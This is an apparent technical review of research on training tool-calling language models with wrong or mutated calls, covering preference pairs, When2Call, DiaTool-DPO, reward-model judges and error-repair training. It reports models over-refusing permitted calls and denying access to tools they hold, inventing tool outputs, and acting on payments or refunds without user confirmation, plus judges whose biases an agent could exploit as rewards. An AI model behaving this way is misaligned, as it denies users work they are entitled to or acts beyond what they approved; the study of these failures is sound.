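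A direct test would take EffectWorld's SFT model and train one copy on several thousand wrong-value pairs and another on only the good turns from those pairs. Both would then need many new requests that depend on exact values, in the office and in the shop. If the negatives helped in the office and hurt in the shop, both studies would be right about the tools they tested. If they helped in both places, the other classes would be the likely cause of EffectWorld's losses. If they helped in neither, RISE's extra points probably came from something else, such as further training. (EffectWorld offers a little evidence against further training as the cause, because the control's 300 extra steps made no measurable difference. RISE's models may have stopped SFT at an earlier stage, however.)

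Xiong and colleagues could partly answer this question without training new models. They could test their existing pre-DPO models on ToolBench, ACEBench and DICE-Bench, which would show whether DPO helps or hurts on unfamiliar data.

A third copy of the model should train on its own mistakes, because the source of the negatives may matter more than the loss. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) has the model generate four actions at each step of a correct example, discards any that can't be parsed or that match the correct action, and uses the most probable of the rest as the negative. It collects new mistakes as the model changes. It also keeps an SFT term and varies the tool names and call formats so that the model can't base its preferences on the format.

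On the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 41.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% after SFT. On StableToolBench, a 2-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.1% to 90.9%, so smaller models can benefit too. These gains over plain SFT include the effect of the varied names and formats. In the EffectWorld test, every copy could use the same formats and correct actions, so only the source of the mistakes differed.

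The test would need more tasks than EffectWorld currently has. Even the difference between the control and the SFT model it started from has a 95% interval of −2.9 to +3.5 points in the shop, which is too wide to detect a gain as small as RISE's.

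## Teaching a model when to call, ask or decline

Some requests have no correct call, so there is nothing to mutate and no call to prefer. Take an assistant whose only tool is `search_hotels`:

| Request | Right response |
|---|---|
| "Find the cheapest hotels in Oslo for 19 January" | Call the tool with that date |
| "Find the cheapest hotels in Oslo" | Ask which night |
| "Cancel my hotel in Oslo for 19 January" | Say that it can search for hotels but can't cancel a booking |

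A search for 20 January is wrong in all three cases. Training against that search makes it less likely, but doesn't teach the model what to do instead.

Training on pairs of correct and mutated calls has little effect on whether the model calls a tool, asks or declines. The first token of the reply determines whether the model makes a call, since it is either the marker that opens a tool call or the first word of a sentence. Both calls in a pair begin with the same marker, so its probability cancels out of the DPO comparison. An SFT term on the correct call does train the model to produce the marker, but that only teaches it to call more often.

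Penalizing the marker itself isn't enough either. Suppose that for the cancellation request, the model opens a call with probability 0.90, asks a question with 0.08 and declines with 0.02. If the penalty cuts the probability of a call to 0.50 and the other two grow in proportion, the probability of asking rises to 0.40 and that of declining to only 0.10. The model would then often ask for a booking number that it can't use. To teach it to decline, a developer needs a correct example of declining, either alone or as the preferred response in a pair.

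### Four possible responses in When2Call

Ross and colleagues built When2Call, a test and training set, around four types of response: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question, and a statement that the model can't answer. Every request needs live information, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always made up.

They made three versions of existing requests whose correct calls were known. The first is unchanged. For the second, a language model removed a required detail, so the right response is to ask for it. The third is a new request on the same subject that the tool can't fulfill, such as asking for a student's grades when the tool only holds student records. A manual check of 50 requests of this third kind found faults in 9, mostly vague wording or references to things the user never mentioned.

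The test has 3,652 requests, each with four prepared responses. The response to which the model assigns the highest probability, after an adjustment for length, counts as its choice. Llama 3.1 70B chose the tool call for nearly every request that needed one, but also for 1,009 of the 1,062 requests that lacked a necessary detail and 1,030 of the 1,295 that no offered tool could serve.

It is easy to overcorrect. When Ross and colleagues added training examples that randomly paired tools with unrelated requests, their 4-billion-parameter model did better on When2Call but became too reluctant to call tools.

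Their preference data therefore has two equal halves. In one half, the better response is the right type and the worse one is a different type, chosen at random. In the other half, the better response is a correct call and the worse one is the same call with required parameters removed, values changed or, if the request needs several calls, some calls dropped. Ross and colleagues added this half to keep the model from losing its ability to call tools. Both responses in most of these pairs start with the same marker, so this half should make calls more exact rather than more frequent.

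They trained on these pairs with *reward-aware preference optimization* (RPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a gap of a certain size between the two responses instead of widening it without limit. The table compares RPO with adding When2Call's correct responses to the SFT data:

| Model and training | When2Call F1 | Correct calls on BFCL (%) | Irrelevance detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary SFT | 29.7 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
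| 4 billion, SFT with When2Call | 48.1 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| 4 billion, ordinary SFT, then RPO | 51.0 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8 billion, ordinary SFT | 31.9 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| 8 billion, SFT with When2Call | 49.4 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| 8 billion, ordinary SFT, then RPO | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

The F1 score is an average over all four types of response. Direct answers are never correct, so a model that gives even one scores zero for that type and at most 75 overall.

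RPO beat SFT with When2Call on every measure in the table. The counts for the 8-billion-parameter model are less one-sided:

| Right response (number of requests) | Ordinary SFT | SFT with When2Call | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call (1,295) | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
| Ask (1,062) | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Decline (1,295) | 218 | 520 | 850 |
| Total correct (3,652) | 1,767 | 2,415 | 2,523 |

RPO outscored SFT only because it did better on requests that the model should decline. When the right response was a call or a question, RPO chose it less often, and it declined 138 requests that needed a call, compared with nine after SFT. Its calls on BFCL were more accurate, though. BFCL requires the model to write its own calls and checks their values, so training on altered calls may have helped there. Ross and colleagues report no run without the altered calls, so the effect of those calls is unknown.

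Testing with prepared responses may also understate RPO's lead, because a model trained on When2Call learns particular phrasings. In another test, the models wrote their own replies to 300 of the requests, and GPT-4 Turbo sorted the replies by type. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.3 after RPO and 48.6 after SFT, and the larger model scored 66.1 and 57.1.

Later work with reinforcement learning shows that reducing one kind of wrong response can increase another. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded Qwen3-4B-Thinking for choosing the right type of response on When2Call's training data. The model's rate of calling tools it had not been offered fell from 41.5% to 5.7%, but its rate of made-up direct answers rose from 17.1% to 24.8%. Accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 72.5%, and the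 score on BFCL's multi-turn conversations dropped from 52.0 to 22.8.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the reward to TRUST, which gives the most credit for the right type of response and some for a neighbouring type, such as asking when the model should decline. TRUST also scales this credit by how much more probability the model assigns to right responses than to wrong ones. Accuracy reached 80.8%, made-up answers fell to 5.1%, and the multi-turn score recovered to 49.6. However, calls to unavailable tools rose again to 17.8%.

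### Pairs of whole dialogues

Asking a question is only useful if the model then uses the answer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, therefore pair whole dialogues instead of single responses:

| Request | Better dialogue | Worse dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Has every detail | Calls at once | Asks needless questions, or declines |
| Lacks details | Asks for all of them, then calls | Invents values, asks for only some, or declines |
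| Needs a tool that isn't on offer | Declines | Calls anyway, with or without asking first |

The 16,794 pairs were made from complete requests in a public dataset. ChatGPT removed details from the requests and wrote the missing questions and answers. To create cases for declining, the right tool was removed from the list. Declining is the better choice in only 1,129 of the pairs.

Dialogues differ in length, and not at random. The better dialogue is longer when the model should ask and shorter when it should decline. A plain sum over turns would give the longer dialogue more influence, so Jung and colleagues use a weighted average:

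```
score(dialogue) = β · Σₜ wₜ · log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ),   where Σₜ wₜ = 1
loss            = − log σ( score(better) − score(worse) − ρ )
```

Here *a*ₜ is what the model writes in turn *t*, and *s*ₜ is what it responds to. Earlier turns get slightly larger weights *w*ₜ. With the margin ρ, the loss keeps pushing a pair of dialogues apart for longer, and it still pushes at half strength when the better dialogue leads by ρ.

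Jung and colleagues include a run that most such studies lack, with further SFT on the better dialogues alone. These are the scores of Llama 3 8B on a Korean benchmark, where 1 is perfect:

| Training | Calling | Asking | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| Further SFT on the better dialogues | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.913 |
| DPO without turn weights or margin | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
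| Full DiaTool-DPO | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0.914 | 0.972 | 1.000 |

(The abstract's 94.8% for asking and 91% for declining are shares of GPT-4o's scores, not accuracies.)

Training on correct dialogues alone taught the model to decline as well as the full method did, and to ask as well as plain DPO did. But it nearly halved the calling score, from 59 to 32 of 70, a loss that the pairs prevented. The test is small. All of these scores correspond to whole numbers out of 70 calls, 36 questions and 23 refusals, so the gain in declining is probably two requests. The fall in calling is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test items, though each figure comes from a single training run.

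DiaTool-DPO also didn't improve declining in every model. One of the company's own models, with 8 billion parameters, got better at asking (0.694 to 0.833) but worse at declining (0.913 to 0.826).

Training on examples of both calling and declining doesn't always preserve a model's ability to use tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before using tools. When no tool was available, it invented a tool or its output in 90.2% of cases. They then trained it with DPO on pairs that preferred an honest refusal when the tool was missing and a call when it was present. The rate fell to 55.8%, but the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

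The trade-off can disappear when calling a tool is never right. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that using DPO to train the model not to call tools when none were declared also raised its accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 80.88% to 84.58%. The model did not have to distinguish suitable tools from unsuitable ones.

### Refusals in public training data

Correct examples can also do harm if they show declining in the wrong places. Kovalenko and Redchych found this when they first trained Qwen3-4B on their simulated office and about 15,000 public conversations. About 780 of the public conversations contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". Before training, the model called a tool for all 400 simple BFCL requests. After training, it answered 374 of them without a call, and in 255 of those replies it denied having access to the tool it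 had just received.

The model still solved 99.4% of the familiar office tasks, so those tasks didn't reveal its decline elsewhere. On BFCL's *non-live* requests, which the benchmark's makers wrote themselves, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Irrelevance detection rose to 95.8%, but only because the model refused almost everything.

Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 conversations with refusal phrases and limited how many of the rest could open without a call. Training on the filtered data brought non-live accuracy back to 84.8%, but irrelevance detection dropped to 75.0%, below the untrained model's 88.8%. Every public conversation that remained contained a call, so the filter had removed the useful refusals along with the harmful ones.

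The model's new mistakes were calls to tools that almost fitted the request. It called a tool for the internal rate of return when asked for the external rate, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. Greenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in their models, one of which responded to a request about traffic laws in Texas by searching for lawsuits.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) isolated one cause in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* They gave five models requests whose details fit a tool's parameters but not its purpose, such as a question about a game in the PlayStation store with a tool for Nintendo Switch games. The models called the tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.16% for a random tool. The rate rose as high as 90.4% when the request filled up to four more parameters, and fell when they replaced a parameter with one that the request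 didn't fill. This makes the cancellation request risky, because "Oslo" and "19 January" fill every parameter that `search_hotels` requires.

### Declining for the right reason

Kovalenko and Redchych tried two ways to get the model to decline again, using only correct examples. In one, they removed the needed tool from 10% of the office training tasks, so that the right response was to name what was missing. In the other, they replaced 1,500 public conversations with *near misses*, in which the offered tools relate to the request's subject but can't fulfill the request. They used the untrained model's refusals as the correct answers.

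| Training of Qwen3-4B | Non-live calls (%) | Irrelevance detection (%) | Shop tasks solved (%) | Unconfirmed actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 88.8 | 74.4 | 7 |
| Unfiltered data | 31.4 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 37 |
| Filtered data | 84.8 | 75.0 | 82.6 | 24 |
| Filtered, with missing tools | 87.0 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 42 |
| Filtered, with near misses | 86.7 | 89.6 | 73.9 | 64 |

The examples with missing tools had no effect on irrelevance detection on these requests, and lowered it from 74.4% to 66.4% on requests contributed by users. BFCL always offers a tool with a plausible name, so the cue the model had learned, the absence of such a tool, never appeared. The examples did help with other office tasks. When a user asked for a reply to someone who had never written to them, the model handled 58% of cases correctly, up from 19%.

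The near-miss examples contained the cue that BFCL tests, and irrelevance detection rose by 14.6 points. Accuracy on calls also rose slightly, so the model had not simply become more reluctant to call tools. DiaTool-DPO's gains may therefore not extend to tools that are present but unsuitable, since it creates its cases for declining by removing a tool and is tested on the same kind of case.

In the shop, the model trained with near misses paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 64 times instead of 24, and its success with refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between a tool that fits and one that doesn't made the model quicker to act once it judged that a tool fitted, so it skipped the confirmation. The rise in unconfirmed actions comes from a single training run.

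Smaller models are more likely to learn a general habit, such as not calling tools, than to learn when a call is appropriate. After training with missing tools, Falcon3-3B dropped from 6.20 calls per shop task to 0.01, and its success rate halved. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a 500-million-parameter model whose irrelevance detection rose from 15.3% to 90.7% when multi-turn conversations made up 21% of its training data. The model had learned to stop calling tools rather than to tell matching tools from mismatched ones, so its developer chose to force a call whenever tools are available.

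### Preference pairs or better examples

In When2Call, Ross and colleagues say preference pairs teach a model when to call a tool, ask or decline. Kovalenko and Redchych credit correct examples that show the right cue, though they suggest testing When2Call's approach on near misses. Their experiments don't rule out either view.

When2Call relies on training pairs in which calling, asking and declining are each the better response in some cases and the worse one in others. EffectWorld did not test this contrast. In its refusal pairs, the call is always the better response, and training on them alone made the model call far too readily. It has no pairs in which declining is better than calling an on-topic tool that doesn't fit.

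When2Call lacks EffectWorld's control. The SFT model's training mix included 6,000 When2Call examples, while the RPO model had a separate training stage with at least 10,500 pairs. No run applies SFT to the preferred responses in those pairs, so part of RPO's lead may come from more training or a different balance of examples.

The models also differed in how well they could already decline. Ross and colleagues' models declined poorly after ordinary SFT, with irrelevance detection at about 40%. Qwen3-4B already declined well when Kovalenko and Redchych began training it. Their training damaged that ability, and they restored it with near misses that used the model's own refusals. The final score of 89.6% is not measurably better than the original 88.8%. A developer whose model never learned to decline would need to get correct refusals from a stronger model or from people.

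Even in When2Call, correct examples account for most of the improvement. SFT achieved about 85% of RPO's total F1 gain for both model sizes, or 57% and 71% when GPT-4 Turbo classified the models' own replies. Preference pairs seem most likely to add a clearer boundary between calling and not calling, so that a model learning to ask and decline doesn't stop making calls. DiaTool-DPO provides the best evidence for this, but its SFT run may have lost calling ability because an immediate call is the better dialogue in fewer than half of its pairs. Near misses made up only 7% of EffectWorld's training mix, and its calls improved without any pairs.

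It therefore makes sense to fix the correct examples first and add pairs only if the model still calls tools too often or too rarely. For the hotel assistant, the examples should include requests that differ only in the feature that decides the response: a search with a date, the same search without one, and a cancellation that no tool can carry out. If the assistant later gets a cancellation tool, it also needs examples in which it names the booking and waits for the user to agree.

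## Training judges and error repair with mutated calls

The methods covered so far use wrong calls to change what a model writes on its first attempt. A developer can also use them to train a separate judge of finished calls, since judging a call is a different ability from writing one. Or the developer can leave the wrong call in the conversation and train the tool-using model to correct it.

### How a judge learns from pairs

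A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of a score for every possible next token. Agarwal and colleagues give theirs the tool schemas, the conversation and a finished call. With *r* for the score, *x* for the context, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ for the correct and the wrong call, training minimizes

```
loss = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )  +  η · ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²
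```

The first term is the DPO loss with the judge's scores in place of the log-ratios. If the judge scores the correct hotel call, for 19 January, at 0.75 and the one for the 20th at −0.75, it gives the correct call a 0.82 probability of being better, and the loss is 0.20. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores, so both could drift upwards together. The second term, with η = 0.01, keeps them centred on zero.

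Near misses are safer training material for a judge than for a model that writes calls. A judge's scores don't have to add up to one, so lowering the score of the 20th can't shift probability to the 18th. But a judge can still learn to detect signs that a call was edited instead of learning to detect errors.

### A judge trained on models' own errors

Agarwal and colleagues avoided that problem by using no mutations. They gave requests from public datasets to 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and kept one wrong call per request. They replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings to keep the models from reciting memorized calls. The process produced 180,000 pairs, including 10,000 for requests the tools can't serve. Any call that differed from the reference counted as wrong, so a harmless variant such as "Oslo, Norway" could become a negative here too.

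ToolRM is a set of three trained judges with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On FC-RewardBench, whose 1,500 wrong calls also come from real models and mostly contain subtle errors, the two larger judges beat every other model tested. Even the smallest beat gpt-oss-120B, an open model with about 80 times as many parameters. FC-RewardBench scores also predict how useful a judge is in practice. Across 11 reward models, they had an average correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy of the calls each model picked from 32 candidates.

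The test errors are less independent of the training errors than the different datasets suggest. According to Agarwal and colleagues' counts, 1,088 of the 1,500 wrong calls (73%) come from models that also supplied training errors, and 687 come from one model with half a billion parameters. The results therefore show that the judges recognize real errors of a familiar kind, but are weaker evidence of how well they recognize the rarer mistakes of strong models.

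Choosing among candidates helps small models most. With the largest judge picking from 32 candidates, Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B reached with a single answer. For Qwen3-1.7B on BFCL's single-turn requests, Agarwal and colleagues also break down the errors:

| Error | Single answer | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 321 | 231 |
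| Wrong function name | 62 | 39 |
| Call when no tool fits | 185 | 210 |
| All other errors | 174 | 93 |

Wrong values fell by 28%, but needless calls rose. Only about one training pair in 18 covered requests that no tool could serve, which may be why the judge favoured calls. On multi-turn conversations, the same judge helped all five Qwen3 models tested but hurt all four xLAM models, which their developers had trained specifically for tool use. The largest drop was from 67.0% to 61.6%.

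A judge can also help select correct calls for SFT. Agarwal and colleagues used their judge to rank 16,000 training examples, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the top-ranked half. Average accuracy reached 62.5%, compared with 61.0% when training on all the examples and 58.4% when training on a random half.

### Mutated programs that still run

The closest case of a judge trained partly on invented errors comes from optimization, where a typical problem is to work out how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most. A language model translates the problem into code, and a program called a solver finds the best answer. The code can run and return a number while solving the wrong problem, much as a hotel search can run for the wrong night. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to spot such code.

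They collected negatives in two ways. A model first wrote several programs for each problem, and those that ran but gave the wrong answer became natural negatives. Then ten operators mutated the correct programs, to cover errors that the model rarely made:

| Part of the program | Mutations |
|---|---|
| Variables | Allow fractions where the problem needs whole units; remove a limit |
| Objective | Swap minimize and maximize; flip the sign of a coefficient; drop a term |
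| Constraints | Reverse an inequality; shift a constant; swap two variables; loop over the wrong set; delete a constraint |

Swapping minimize and maximize reverses a program's goal, just as `price_desc` reverses a request for the cheapest hotels. Zhou and colleagues ran every mutated program and kept only those that still returned an answer. This keeps the crudest errors out of the negative examples, such as a program that maximizes cost with no upper limit and therefore has no best answer.

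However, a mutant can pass the filter and still be correct. For example, swapping the variables in *x* + *y* ≤ 10 doesn't change the inequality's meaning, and Zhou and colleagues don't describe a check that would remove such a mutant. Comparing the mutant's answer with the original's would catch it but, as with tool calls, could also discard useful negatives.

The training set had 8,254 pairs. Zhou and colleagues then tested the judge on programs that a model had written in the ordinary way. The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen correct program outranks a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance:

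| Test problems | Same model before training | GPT-4.1 nano | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 0.546 | 0.596 | 0.744 |
| ComplexLP | 0.619 | 0.701 | 0.820 |
| ComplexOR | 0.576 | 0.611 | 0.833 |

(ComplexOR is tiny. The reported percentages fit a set of 18 problems.)

A judge trained on a mixture of natural and invented errors can therefore catch many real ones. How much the invented errors contributed is unknown, because Zhou and colleagues report no judge trained on natural errors alone. Researchers did compare the two sources in work on summaries, and their results suggest that the contribution depends on how closely the invented errors resemble the ones the judge will be used to detect.

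One example suggests that the judge compares the program with the problem instead of looking for signs of editing. The problem required whole units of food, and a correct program with the same requirement scored 0.72. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the problem, so that it allowed fractions, the program's score dropped to 0.41. A developer could test a judge of tool calls the same way, by changing "19 January" to "20 January" in many requests and checking whether the scores of the unaltered calls fall.

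### Testing judges on whole tasks

FC-RewardBench tests judges on single calls. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, in which a judge chooses between two complete attempts at a task, including the tool results. Its 1,171 pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, requests that no tool can serve, and requests an agent should refuse.

About 70% of the attempts come from models working normally. Another 8% contain errors inserted by rule, such as a dropped budget limit, a substituted name or an unnecessary call. For the remaining 22%, a language model made a small edit to a good attempt. These edits change only what the agent writes to the user, not the recorded calls or results, so they are not mutated calls. They test whether a judge notices, for instance, that the agent's answer ignores a change of plan.

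Wang and colleagues discard an edited attempt if its length or formatting would reveal the edit, or if the edit changes the user's request. The length control seems to work in most categories, where the better and worse attempts have nearly the same average length. But in the 51 pairs about refusals, the worse attempts average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, so a judge that simply picked the shorter attempt might do well on those pairs.

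The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly in 70.0% of cases, averaged over seven categories. A specialized reward model with 70 billion parameters reached 69.2%, and a general model with only 4 billion reached 67.4%. The labels come from other language models. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs and mostly agreed with each other, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed with the labels. They also don't break the scores down by how the worse attempt was produced, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether judges find edited failures easier to spot than natural ones.

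Even a judge at this level is useful. When Qwen-Plus chose among four attempts by an agent on version 4 of BFCL, the overall score rose from 48.7 to 55.1. Always choosing the best attempt would have raised it to 61.5, so the judge achieved about half of the possible gain.

The judges tended to favour attempts with unnecessary tool calls, and to give credit for any retry after an error, even one that repeated the failed call exactly. These mistakes would matter more if a developer used the judges' scores as training rewards, because the agent could learn to make unnecessary calls and repeat failed ones.

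### Leaving the wrong call in the conversation

A preference pair treats the wrong call as something the model might write next. In repair training, the model has already written it, and the training target is what should follow. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, built about 5,000 training examples this way. On the hotel search, their procedure would go as follows:

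1. Start from a conversation with a correct call for Oslo on 19 January.
2. Break the call, for example by giving the date as the number 19 instead of text.
3. Have a language model invent the server's reply, such as "Invalid parameter: date must be text in the form YYYY-MM-DD".
4. Show a language model the correct and the broken exchange side by side, and have it write a short *reflection* that explains the error. A person then edits the reflection.
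5. Add the original call as the repair.

The model is trained to write the reflection and the corrected call from everything up to the error message. Two people edited the reflections over 18 days. The corrected calls needed no labelling because they already existed.

Besides corrupting arguments, Su and colleagues create errors by making a call too early, repeating a call, or omitting a call that a later one depends on. In their published recipes, both the premature call and the call after an omission have no arguments. A schema check would reject most of these calls. Much of the data therefore trains the model to respond to obvious failures.

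Training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four attempts at each example, and the reward depends on whether its calls match the originals exactly and how closely its reflection resembles the edited one. The wrong call appears only in the input, so the model never learns to produce it. A developer using SFT on the whole conversation would have to exclude the wrong call from the loss, or the model would learn to make the mistake before fixing it.

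The table shows results before and after training, in percent. The repair scores come from about 1,000 further examples with the same four kinds of damage:

| Model | Repaired at first try | Repaired within five tries | BFCL, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 → 4.7 | 6.8 → 26.4 | 5.12 → 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.4 → 9.3 | 8.0 → 11.4 | 11.00 → 14.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.6 → 14.9 | 10.6 → 19.5 | 16.25 → 20.75 |

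Every score rose, but the trained models still failed to repair at least 85% of the calls on the first try. GPT-4o mini repaired only 6.1%, so the scoring is probably strict about which repairs count. Part of the gain doesn't need training, since a prompt that asked Llama to reflect before repairing raised its score within five tries from 6.8% to 12.6%. SFT on the examples raised it to 16.9%, and reinforcement learning to 26.4%.

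The BFCL gains are more interesting because those conversations don't begin with a planted error. But each repair example also rewards the model for writing a correct call, and Su and colleagues report no control run, so practice at writing correct calls could explain some or all of the improvement.

### Why a failed call invites repetition

Repair training assumes that seeing a failed call and its error message helps a model avoid that call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that it made them more likely to repeat the call. Gumaan used eight mutation operators to turn correct calls in a simulated office into failing ones, such as by dropping a required argument, making a tool's name plural or writing a date the way a person would. Gumaan then measured how likely each model was to write the failed call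 with and without that call and its error message earlier in the conversation.

The failed call became more likely in all six models, by an average of 1.03 nats per token, or a factor of 2.8. In a choice between the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but it gained much less.

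To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded," and still saw 83% of the increase. The models were mostly copying text from the conversation, and the wording of the message made little difference. A longer message that named the right argument had no measurable effect, while quoting the failed call made a repeat slightly more likely. In a separate test on repairing Python programs, the error messages pushed the models away from the faulty code, but the effect of copying was many times larger.

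Exact repeats were less consistent across models. When each model wrote its single most likely text, an average of 19% of outputs repeated the failed call word for word. The three SmolLM2 models produced nearly all of these repeats, at rates of 27% to 43%. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated the call in 3% of its outputs, and the other two models never did.

Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B carry out 24 office tasks on its own, with different ways of recording failures:

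| After a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the error | 16% | 33% |
| Keep both, but block the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failure worked worst because it restored the conversation that had led to the failed call, so a model that always writes its most likely text will write the same call again. The two methods that acted on the text of the failed call reduced repetition but solved no more tasks. There were only 24 tasks, so a difference of 9 points is two tasks.

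These results don't contradict Su and colleagues', whose models were larger and had practised repairs. Rewarding the correct call directly discourages copying the failed one, and the tendency to copy was already weaker in Gumaan's larger models. No one has yet measured this tendency before and after repair training. The results do suggest that reflections in the training data may be safer if they don't quote the wrong value, because quoting it puts a second copy into the conversation. For example, a reflection could read "the date had the wrong format" without repeating the date. A developer could also replace the failed call with a description of it, both in training and in use.

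### Errors that come without a message

In both studies, every broken call leads to some sign of trouble. When Su and colleagues corrupt an argument, they always replace the server's reply with an error. If the corruption changed the date from the 19th to the 20th, the training example would show the server rejecting a date that the real server accepts. In use, the server would return a list of hotels, so a model that had learned to reflect after an error message would not be prompted to do so.

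Zhou and colleagues let a model revise its optimization programs up to three times. It corrected 66.7% of the programs that failed to run or that the solver reported as infeasible, but only 21.4% of those that ran but solved the wrong problem. The experiment used prompting, so training might narrow the gap, but only if the training data includes silent errors like these.

For tool calls, a developer could create such data by running the mutated call and keeping the real reply. The example would then contain a request for 19 January, a search for the 20th and a normal list of hotels for the 20th. In its reflection, the model would have to compare the request with the call, because nothing else is wrong. RISE's servers could supply the replies. The data would also need many examples in which the call is right and the model continues. Otherwise the model could learn to doubt every result and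 search again.

This still only works when an error can be undone. A search can easily be run again, but a hotel may not refund a booking for the wrong night, so the booking call has to be checked before it runs. A judge can do that because it needs only the request, the schema and the proposed call. Zhou and colleagues use their judge in a similar way, accepting the first program if it scores above 0.6 and otherwise searching for a better one. On NL4Opt, this solved 87.9% of problems with an average of 10.2 model calls, compared with 88.8% and 26.8 calls at the strictest threshold they tried.

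Judging a call against a fixed score threshold is harder than choosing between two calls. Training on pairs teaches a judge to rank calls for the same request, but a score of 0.6 may reflect a different likelihood of correctness for a hotel booking than for a calendar search. A developer would need to set the threshold using new calls whose correctness is known, and probably set it separately for tools whose effects can't be undone.
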